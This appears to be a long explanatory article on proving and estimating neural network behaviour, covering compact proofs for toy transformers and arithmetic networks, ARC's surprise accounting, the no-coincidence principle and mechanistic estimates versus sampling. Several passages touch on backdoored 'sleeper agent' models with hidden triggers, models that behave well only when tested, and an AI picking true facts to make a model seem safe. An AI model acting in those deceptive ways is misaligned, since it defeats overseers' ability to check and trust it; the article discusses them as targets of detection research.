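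Proof length is useful as a measure of explanations because it is hard to cheat. The shortest description of a perfect model of this kind is "it outputs the largest number". This leaves out how the model does it, so it doesn't reduce the work of confirming that a particular set of weights does it. At the other extreme, the complete list of weights is a perfectly accurate explanation, but people who have only that list still need the brute-force proof.

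### The part that resisted shortening

Every proof multiplies out the copying table, so v²d appears in every growth rate below the cubic one. The researchers can confirm that the table copies by looking at all 4,096 entries, but they don't have a shorter argument for why the matrices behind it produce that result.

The model has to represent 64 tokens with lists of only 32 numbers, so its copying table can't be an exact identity table, with the same positive number along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The model needs some arrangement in which the right answer usually gets the highest score even though the tokens overlap. Gross and colleagues suspect that they couldn't shorten this part of the proof because they don't understand that arrangement. They tried to extend their methods for bounding errors to the copying table, but it wasn't clear how.

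Gross judges interpretability harshly by this standard. He told Filan that existing explanations let people do a little better than brute force when proofs are long, and slightly better than a vacuous bound when they are very short. For current language models, he expects that simple observations, such as that a network treats two capitalisations of a word the same, could shorten a proof without ruining the bound. He thinks most more complicated explanations would ruin it.

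He doesn't conclude that interpretability has failed, since most of it aims to discover how a model works, not to rule out every exception. In the max-of-four model, he believes the team has found the main structure but may be missing details of how small, apparently random numbers cancel out. Pessimal ablation can't use this cancellation unless someone proves that it occurs. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate the typical effect of these numbers instead of assuming the worst.

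## Proofs for arithmetic networks, and why error bounds grow

The max-of-four model is unusually easy to prove things about because it has no ReLUs. Two follow-up studies, both involving Gross, extended the method to small networks with ReLUs. Other researchers had already published explanations of how these networks work, so the proofs could also test those explanations.

### Competing explanations of the same network

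Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements. The network reads two of them, x and y, and has to output xy, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. It has one layer of 128 neurons and gives each possible answer z the score

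b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ are tables of numbers that neuron i has learned, with one entry per rearrangement, and b(z) is a constant for each answer. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, uses its ReLUs to multiply the two matrices, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), the same set-up led to a different explanation, in which each neuron helps to rule out a set of answers, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. (These are probably the contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall.)

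Wu and colleagues found that both explanations describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and rearranging the five objects simply swaps these vectors around. There is a neuron for every pair of vectors, 25 in all. Changing the input only changes which neuron plays which role, so the sum over all the neurons depends only on

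x⁻¹zy⁻¹,

where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This expression is "change nothing" exactly when z = xy. The network therefore treats all 14,400 inputs alike, and if the right answer wins by some margin on one of them, it wins by the same margin on all of them.

That symmetry shortens the proof. A program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and runs it once to find the margin. For each input, it then computes an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must give the right answer. The real network's accuracy is therefore guaranteed to be at least the share of inputs that pass this test.

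The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Its advantage should increase for larger groups, because its work grows with the square of the number of rearrangements, while the work for brute force grows with the cube. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%. It was close to 100% for about half of the networks (at least 95% for 45 of the 100) and 0% for most of the rest. A proof based on the second of the older explanations guaranteed 0% for every network, because the possible error was always larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues also couldn't get a useful bound from the first explanation, which leaves the ReLUs as a black box.

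When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 didn't fit their explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a vector that should have been the same for every neuron varied, and these networks also tended to have larger weights and perform worse. The average guarantee for the 55 networks that did fit was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the older explanations describe, so without the failed proofs, the researchers might have missed these gaps in their understanding.

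The explanation failed for 48% of the networks trained on rearrangements of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on a 60-member subset of the rearrangements of five. To make the missing pairs less common in the second group, the researchers doubled the number of neurons and changed a training setting, but this had no significant effect. They also tried to bound the networks' loss, which depends on the probability a network assigns to the right answer, but got no meaningful bounds.

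A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the program returns a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives. The researchers could therefore generate several versions of their explanation for each network and keep the one with the best result. A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

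Experiments on the networks were less able to distinguish between the explanations. Supporters of the second explanation had altered parts of a network and found the effects they expected. For example, reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs for both inputs left it intact. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on networks that add on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, the numbers can't form the sets that this explanation requires, yet every alteration had an effect in the same direction as before.

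### A ReLU layer that computes an integral

In the other study, *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also trained networks to do clock arithmetic, using 512 neurons and a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 = 11. Such a network represents a number a as a point on a circle at the angle ka, for a few values of k. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2, so the network still has to double the angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed that the ReLU layer does this, but only by running it on every input.

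Yip and colleagues worked out how. Each neuron has an angle φ at which it reads the input, and its effect on the score for answer c follows a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. With s = k(a + b)/2, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one box, and the total area of the boxes approximates the area under the curve, as in a school exercise on integration.

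The proof bounds the error using the fact that the slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2. At a distance d from the point where a neuron samples it, the curve can rise or fall by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum deviations gives one error bound that holds for every a, b and c. Computing this bound takes work proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the network on all its inputs.

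In the network studied most closely, the bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on k. The actual error was between 3% and 5%. A bound below 100% is non-vacuous, but it only limits how badly the layer approximates the integral and doesn't guarantee how often the network gives the right answer.

They trained 150 more networks, bringing the total to 151. In 100 of these, all the neurons read and wrote at matching frequencies, as the explanation requires. The integral was a good approximation in 82% of the cases they checked in those 100 networks. In those cases, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

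The integral alone did not fully explain the network's scores. It predicts a weak signal for certain pairs of numbers, but an older formula without this weakness fits the actual scores better (R² = 0.98, against 0.86). The researchers traced the difference to a fainter second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer for the pairs where the main signal is weak.

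The researchers don't fully understand why the approximation is as good as it is. The boxes overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, so many of the errors cancel. The researchers had no quick way to calculate how much cancels, so their proof adds up the errors as if they all had the same sign.

### Why worst-case errors grow

An explanation usually leaves some *structureless error*, a difference from the real model in which nobody has found a pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, which is the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

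Suppose an explanation of a 100-layer network is off by up to 1% at each layer. If every error is in the same direction, they multiply to

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70,

an error of 170%. If each is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others, most of them cancel and the total is typically about √100 × 1% = 10%.

Errors within a single layer behave similarly. Take a score that is the sum of 4,096 terms, each of which is off by one unit in either direction. The worst possible total is 4,096 units. If the signs are independent, the average of the squared total is

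E[(e₁ + … + e₄₀₉₆)²] = Σ E[eᵢ²] + Σ E[eᵢeⱼ] = 4,096 + 0,

because the products of different errors average to zero. A typical total is therefore √4,096 = 64 units. If the right answer leads by 500 units, independent errors would almost never change the result, but a worst-case proof can't guarantee it. The chance that all 4,096 signs agree is less than one in 10^1,232.

For any one input, a computer could add up the actual errors. But the signs of the errors change from input to input, so the sum would have to be computed separately for each one, which is brute force again. A short proof needs a reason why the errors cancel on all the inputs.

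Gross and colleagues encountered this in the max-of-four model. In one attempt, they approximated each of the four matrices behind the attention table separately, instead of the table itself, and assumed that the approximation errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. Tracking the errors more carefully gave the "quadratic" proofs loose but non-trivial guarantees. The researchers suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small.

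A proof can't just assume that the errors are random, and that assumption may be false. Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers with random numbers of a similar size and found that the bound for the real model was about four standard deviations worse than for the random versions, apparently because training had left some pattern in the real leftovers.

In the max-of-four model, people can avoid part of the problem by multiplying the matrices together. Gross told Filan that this would be computationally feasible even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But matrices with ReLUs between them can't be multiplied into one, and considering all the ways the ReLUs could respond takes about as much work as running the model on every input.

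### Proofs from the features of a language model

Some researchers have started to adapt the method to language models, using *crosscoders*. A crosscoder is a second network that expresses the activations from all of a model's layers as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a phrase.

In the interview with Filan, Gross outlined how to turn a crosscoder into a proof. Someone first records which features are active on every piece of text in a dataset. This takes a lot of computation, but it counts as part of finding the proof rather than checking it. The checker computes how well the model would perform if the features described it perfectly, then has to bound the difference from the real model. Tracing that difference through the network for each text would save no computation, so the checker handles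 each feature once and limits how much any two features can affect each other.

A dictionary of 100,000 features has about five billion pairs, and each pair takes roughly as much work as running the model once. Gross acknowledged that the proof might not be shorter than brute force. He also expected the guarantees to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as texts, because the error bounds grow as they pass through the layers.

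*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such a proof in principle and derives a formula for the part of the error that comes from features interacting. The formula is useful even without a meaningful guarantee. Penalising interactions during training produced crosscoders that preserve 60% of the performance of a model's ReLU-type layers when each neuron may respond to only one feature at a time, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders. The researchers also found significant interactions in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger.

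### Whether proofs can cover large models

The Alignment Research Center helped fund the max-of-four study, but concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard. Suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes the signal to a later neuron. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, someone has to rule out every combination of other neurons that could cancel the signal, whereas researchers normally assume that no such combination exists until somebody finds one.

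ARC adds that an absence of structure is hard to prove in general. The digits of π look random, so about a tenth of them should be zeros, but proving this is considered out of reach. The comparison with networks is imperfect, because π has infinitely many digits and there may be no proof at all. A network with a limited input length has finitely many inputs, so any true claim about its accuracy can be proved by brute force, though there may be no proof short enough to use.

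The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an absence of pattern can sometimes be proved. Give each whole number the value 0 if any prime factor repeats, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the sum of these values up to N grows hardly faster than √N, much like a sum of random signs. Alpöge and Claude proved this after mathematicians had failed to for 167 years. But even the shortened proof is long, and it concerns a sequence with a simple definition. The errors in a trained network have no such definition, and they are different in every network.

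Gross told Filan that he hadn't yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, as long as people are willing to change the model. They could fine-tune it to remove small numbers that do nothing. Other small errors are side effects of parts that the model needs, so the model would have to arrange those parts more systematically. For instance, random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this means comparing every pair. If the model used vectors that follow a rule, one argument could cover them all.

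There is little evidence so far that this works at scale, and some that it makes models less accurate. Among the image classifiers that Kaulen trained to make proofs easier, the one meant to withstand larger changes was much less accurate on unaltered images. Gross himself thinks people would accept the drawbacks only where the stakes are extremely high. He doesn't expect proofs much shorter than brute force for large models as companies currently deploy them. He and ARC therefore largely agree about existing models, but they disagree about whether it is worth trying to build models that are easier to prove things about.

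Gross's other hope is that AI will write the proofs. This looks much more plausible than it did when he gave the interview in early 2025, before AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Automation solves the problem of finding a proof, and may also find patterns in a network that people have missed. But if the errors in a network have no structure, there may be no short proof.

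*Guaranteed safe AI*, a research programme that David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024, aims for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Filan pointed out that it's somewhat unclear whether the guarantees should cover the AI itself or what it produces. Gross strongly prefers guarantees about what it produces. In a critical system, he would have a general-purpose model write an ordinary program for the task, and then prove that the program is safe. The program would be much smaller than the model, and people have decades of experience proving things about software.

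Such proofs are still long. Gross estimates that software verification has traditionally needed 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, so a proof about the 30 million lines of Linux could take up to three billion lines. According to de Moura, current methods of independent checking can't handle a proof that long. Filan also questioned whether ordinary programs can do every critical job. Aircraft still have pilots and airports have human controllers, apparently because nobody has written a program that performs as well. Gross replied that people could study a network that does the job, extract the principles it uses, and have an AI use them to write a new system that is easier to prove things about. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible for a task that currently needs a large model.

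It is also unclear what to prove, since safety has no formal definition. Gross argues that even a narrow claim can be valuable if the proof has no exceptions. His example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Proving this would also prove that attackers can't run whatever code they like in the browser, because such code could print a document. An estimate that unrequested printing is very rare would not rule out such an attack.

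## Heuristic arguments: revisable estimates and how to score them

When nobody can prove that the small errors in a network cancel out, people can still estimate what happens if they do. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind such estimates. If nobody knows of a relation between two quantities X and Y, assume that there isn't one, which gives

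E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y],

where E is the average. If someone later points out a relation, revise the estimate.

Nobody has found a reason for one digit to be more common than another in π, so the default guess is that a tenth of its digits are zeros. Nobody has found a relation between neighbouring digits either, so about one neighbouring pair in a hundred should be two zeros. This reasoning is a *heuristic argument*. It is *defeasible*, meaning a new discovery could overturn the conclusion even though every step was reasonable at the time.

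Prime numbers show how a revision works. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by two. But a prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, this raises the estimate by about 30%. The same starting assumption gives the same estimate for pairs that differ by one, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of x and x + 1 is always even.

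Before anyone notices the problem with even numbers, the argument gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many such pairs exist. Christiano and colleagues point out that this kind of probability accounts only for chance, and not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a relation.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a more gradual example. For the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, treating fourth powers as randomly scattered gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Checking a = 6 by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another solution, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers are also unevenly spaced and leave only certain remainders when divided by 5, which raises the estimate to 2.2%. For cubes, the argument implies that solutions almost certainly exist, but there are none. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one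 by a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

Such reversals seem to be unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, while the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, though very sparse. Noam Elkies found one in 1988.

### How this differs from proof and from sampling

A heuristic argument is usually much easier to find than a proof, because it takes into account only the patterns people have noticed, while a proof has to rule out every pattern that could change the answer.

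Counting the zeros in the first million digits of π and expecting the same share in the next million is sampling. The heuristic argument gives an estimate of one tenth without counting any digits. Christiano and colleagues call sampling *inductive* because it involves inferring from some outputs that there must be a common cause, which will affect other outputs too. They want *deductive* estimates, which start from a thing's definition and work forwards to its behaviour.

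Proponents of heuristic arguments admit that sampling is often more convincing. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is stronger evidence than a heuristic argument that it nearly always outputs 1, because no overlooked pattern could undermine it. But sampling doesn't explain why the circuit behaves this way. It would give the same result if someone had made the circuit unreadable without changing what it computes.

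Sampling also can't measure very rare events. SHA-256 is a hash function with a 256-bit output. If the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that all of them are 0 is 2⁻²⁵⁶. Sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish that probability from 2⁻⁵¹², while the heuristic estimate takes one pass through the function's definition. ARC therefore hopes that heuristic arguments could detect a model with a rare trigger that no tester would find.

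### An estimate for the max-of-four transformer

ARC tried the approach on the transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. Gabriel Wu, then a visiting researcher, drafted a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, while the true figure is 99.92%. ARC reports that Wu's estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

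The proof has to add up the errors as if they all counted against the right answer. Because the estimate treats the errors as unrelated, most of them cancel, and it can count as correct many inputs that the proof cannot.

The estimate comes with no guarantee. Unlike a proved lower bound, it can be higher than the true accuracy if the errors are related in a way that nobody noticed. Gross and colleagues had already found that the leftovers in this model aren't quite random. The researchers could compare the estimate with this model's exact accuracy, but they couldn't do that for a large model.

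### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues judged a proof by its length and its tightness, which have different units, so there is no obvious way to trade one against the other. ARC proposes to measure heuristic explanations in a single unit, the bit. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A coin that lands heads has 1 bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row have 10. ARC's *surprise accounting* adds two amounts:

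total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits needed to specify the facts it relies on, each of which could have been different. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows those facts.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half feeds them through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with a NOT on some of the connections. The bottom half has the same shape and takes the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit has output TRUE on every input tried.

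Without an explanation, we would treat the output for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs as equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE. 256 TRUEs would then have a surprise of 256 bits.

**The final gate** is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits.

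Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs, counting the two connections into the final gate as one pair. In each of the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits, one per pair, which brings the explanation's total to 16 bits.

In return, the two halves now seem to pull in opposite directions. Next to the inputs, the signals in each pair are exact opposites, which is a correlation of −1. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs are opposites too. If both gates are of the same kind, ARC's approximation treats the relation as lost. Someone who hasn't yet seen a pattern in the gates expects each case half the time, so the correlation halves at each of the three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate.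 An OR is FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which now happens less often. The chance of TRUE rises to

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 bits, one per pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, which say how to negate a combination of ANDs and ORs, the bottom half is now the exact negation of the top half. "A or not A" is always true, so no surprise is left.

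| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The score ranks the earlier explanations even though, unlike the last one, they aren't proofs. It also gives a reason to dislike the brute-force proof, which is valid but has 256 steps that each work out for no apparent reason. This makes the proof as surprising as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

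Including the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the total and removes only slightly more than that. If it had added one more bit, the total would have gone up. A search that considered one pattern at a time and kept only improvements would then have stopped at 107.25 bits and missed the explanation that totals 23. ARC hopes to find explanations of real networks with gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train them, so this kind of dead end could matter.

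### When a lookup table is good enough

Surprise accounting also applies to behaviour that has no neat explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Without an explanation, its perfect score has a surprise of 1,000 bits. A table of the answers removes that surprise but takes 1,000 bits to write down, so the total stays the same. If the answers are random, no other explanation would lower the total either, and ARC would accept the table as good enough. If the answers follow a rule that takes 50 bits to describe, the rule is a far better explanation than the table.

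To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. In the example, ARC's researchers chose the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR, so they know there is no further structure except by chance. For a trained network, the selection comes from training and is much harder to measure.

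The counting also depends on judgement. Counting one bit per pair assumes that each pair was equally likely to match or differ. That is reasonable for a small circuit, but someone explaining a language model has to decide what would have been likely in the first place. Christiano and colleagues had earlier considered penalizing an explanation for its length, but they rejected this exact form because length is only a crude guide to how many coincidences an explanation contains.

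### Whether every coincidence has an explanation

A score helps only if there are good explanations to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a *no-coincidence principle*, according to which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, a mathematician could point to something that would make this seem natural. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) discusses the principle as one of the ways mathematicians decide what to believe before they have a proof.

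There is some historical support for the idea that heuristic arguments can explain mathematical patterns. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those which leave 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation, though their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard.

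Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. A circuit is *reversible* if its output always determines its input. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

If C behaved like a random shuffle, P would be extraordinarily unlikely. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

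(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 10 is already about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, but for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns n zeros at the end into n ones.

The conjecture is that a fast checker exists which reads the circuit together with a short piece of advice, and that

- for every circuit with property P, some advice makes the checker accept;
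- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice serves as the explanation. It must point out enough structure to make P plausible, but it doesn't have to prove P. For example, if a circuit doesn't change its first n bits, the estimated chance that P holds rises to about 37%. The checker has to accept this structure as a possible reason for P, even though many circuits with it don't have the property.

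This is why the conjecture requires the checker to reject only 99% of random circuits. If it required 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers also believe is false.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and describes it as partly supporting its whole research agenda, but hadn't worked on it directly for some time when it published the post. The researchers expect that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, they acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. They had proved a simpler version, about counting triangles in networks of points and lines, but it held for uninteresting reasons. In ARC's experiments, Neyman adds, small circuits with property P had very obvious structure,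 which is weak evidence about large ones.

One commenter objected that most true statements have no short explanation. If someone runs an arbitrary program for 15,000 steps and it hasn't stopped, it may simply never stop. Hilton replied that the principle doesn't cover ordinary luck. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will happen for no particular reason. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is too unlikely to have turned up by chance among the possibilities considered. This makes the principle more plausible, but it leaves open whether everything people want to know about a trained network is surprising enough to qualify.

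### Arguments chosen to mislead

A valid proof is equally good whoever wrote it, but to judge a heuristic argument, people also have to know how someone chose it. Suppose we add 100 numbers, of which half are +1 and half are −1. The default estimate of the total is 0, which is correct. If someone reveals only the 50 numbers that are +1, every fact in the argument is true, but the estimate for the other 50 stays at 0 and the estimated total rises to 50.

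Letting an opponent answer doesn't always help. Suppose a third of the numbers are +2 and the rest are −1, so they again average 0. In each round, one side reveals a +2, the other replies with a −1, and the estimate rises by 1. If the list is finite, the opponent eventually brings the estimate back close to 0, but only after nearly every number has been revealed. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite sum with a finite value for which the estimate grows forever.

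They think the problem may be limited to badly behaved quantities like these, but say that it would call the whole project into question if it also affected ordinary ones. For an explanation of an AI model, it matters who or what does the searching. An automatic search for low total surprise isn't aimed at a particular answer, but an AI system that aims to make people trust a model could look for the true facts that make the model seem safest.

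### No agreed way to compute the estimate

Heuristic arguments have nothing comparable to Lean's kernel, which applies fixed rules to decide whether a proof is valid. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that there has been little work on the rules that govern them.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a program for computing such estimates should have, but they knew of no program with all six. For instance, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and giving the program the same argument twice should not change its estimate. The program also should not give a negative estimate for a quantity once it has a proof that the quantity can't be negative.

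Their own best attempt keeps track of some of the relations between quantities and treats the rest as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The program knows that the covariance of X and Y, a measure of how far they move together, is 0.9, and that the same is true of Y and Z. It hasn't computed the covariance of X and Z, so it assumes 0. Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

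A square can't have a negative average. The mistake is assuming 0, because X and Z can't be unrelated if both closely follow Y. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the result to 0.42. But for relations among larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues don't know how to find a sensible default in a reasonable amount of time. Assuming no relation is therefore simple only until people know some of the relations, after which it isn't obvious what to assume about the others.

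### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Even with a good formal language, someone would have to find an explanation for each network. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies this search as the most likely point of failure, because there is no simple argument that it should be feasible.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, became convinced that it isn't. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his three posts on the subject. His greatest worry concerns *empirical regularities*, facts that a model has picked up from its training data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the full reason is in the history of the United States, which nobody can find in the weights. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it could also take as given that the model behaves well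 whenever someone tests it, the explanation would fail to expose a model that only pretends to behave well. Matolcsi knew of no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

He also doubts that a search would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory of gravity. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would probably be better by most measures, including total surprise. A search could therefore use up its compute on physics that the model never learned, before reaching anything relevant to deception.

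Matolcsi is also sceptical of the no-coincidence principle. His most difficult example for the principle is the Hadamard conjecture, about square tables of +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find any simple argument for it. He gives ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of working, and recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

One of those colleagues at first hoped to postpone dealing with empirical regularities. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that every realistic application has to deal with them, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data.

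ARC's executive director, who describes the renewed push for mechanistic explanations in *Returning to ARC*, gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC now intends to take only facts about the data as given and to explain everything the network computes from them. It would then draw Matolcsi's line by preferring simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would have to break it down further. ARC also wouldn't need to decide in advance what deserves an explanation. A network with a trillion weights would get one explanation of about the same size, and a program would work out minor details from it only when someone asked for them.

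This reply removes some of the vagueness that Matolcsi complained about, but it makes the goal much more ambitious. It is also still a plan, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand even its network of 432 weights, which does a purely mathematical task and so contains no empirical regularities.

Opinion of the approach has moved in both directions. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* partly retracts its author's earlier vocal criticism, after about three months spent at ARC. Matolcsi reports that ARC has put the general formal language on hold. Winer, a researcher there, says much of the newer work grew out of the matching sampling principle, which is easier to test because researchers can run an estimate and a sample on the same network and see which is more accurate.

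## Estimates computed from weights, compared with sampling

A *mechanistic estimate* is a number that an algorithm deduces from a network's weights and structure. A fair comparison with sampling gives both methods the same amount of computation and measures which comes closer to the true value. Sampling is hard to beat because its error shrinks steadily as the number of runs grows, regardless of the network's internal structure. ARC's researchers can now beat it with mechanistic estimates on some networks with random weights, but they have had much less success with trained networks.

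### The matching sampling principle

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman gives an example of how much work structure can save. Suppose a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the internals of the network show that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

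Suppose three conditions each occur in one run in a million, independently of one another. Random testing would need about 10^18 runs to find one where all three occur, but roughly three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately. Multiplying those chances gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause triggered all three, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

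Few networks will be that tidy, so ARC's general conjecture is only that mechanistic estimates can *match* sampling. Neyman explains why with a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its true average output is 0.49, while a naive argument gives 0.5. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs, but a mechanistic estimator has to find a reason for it. The reason may be that some gates share inputs, which makes their outputs related, and an explanation can describe that relationship. Or it may be that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains that 49%, but an estimator that has identified the ten bits can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average. With time for only 512 of them, it would do just slightly better than sampling.

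The formal version starts with an architecture M, which is the layout of a network before anyone fills in the weights. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every set of weights θ there should be an explanation π that is at most a constant multiple of the size of θ. Given θ, π, a context c and a tolerance ε, the estimator must

- take no longer than a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network;
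- be at least as accurate as sampling, in the sense that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)];

- be mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, G can take about as long as 10,000 runs would, and its error must be no larger than that of their average.

The principle splits the input into a context c and a remainder x so that the explanation can't contain the answer in advance. Without the split, the explanation could include "this network fails on 0.3% of inputs", and G could copy that figure. With it, the explanation is written first, then c is chosen at random, and G has to estimate the average output for that c. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible contexts, too many for an explanation the size of a network to store an answer for each. G only has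 to do well on average over contexts. Requiring accuracy on every one would be too much, because c could be an arbitrary computer program that the network then runs.

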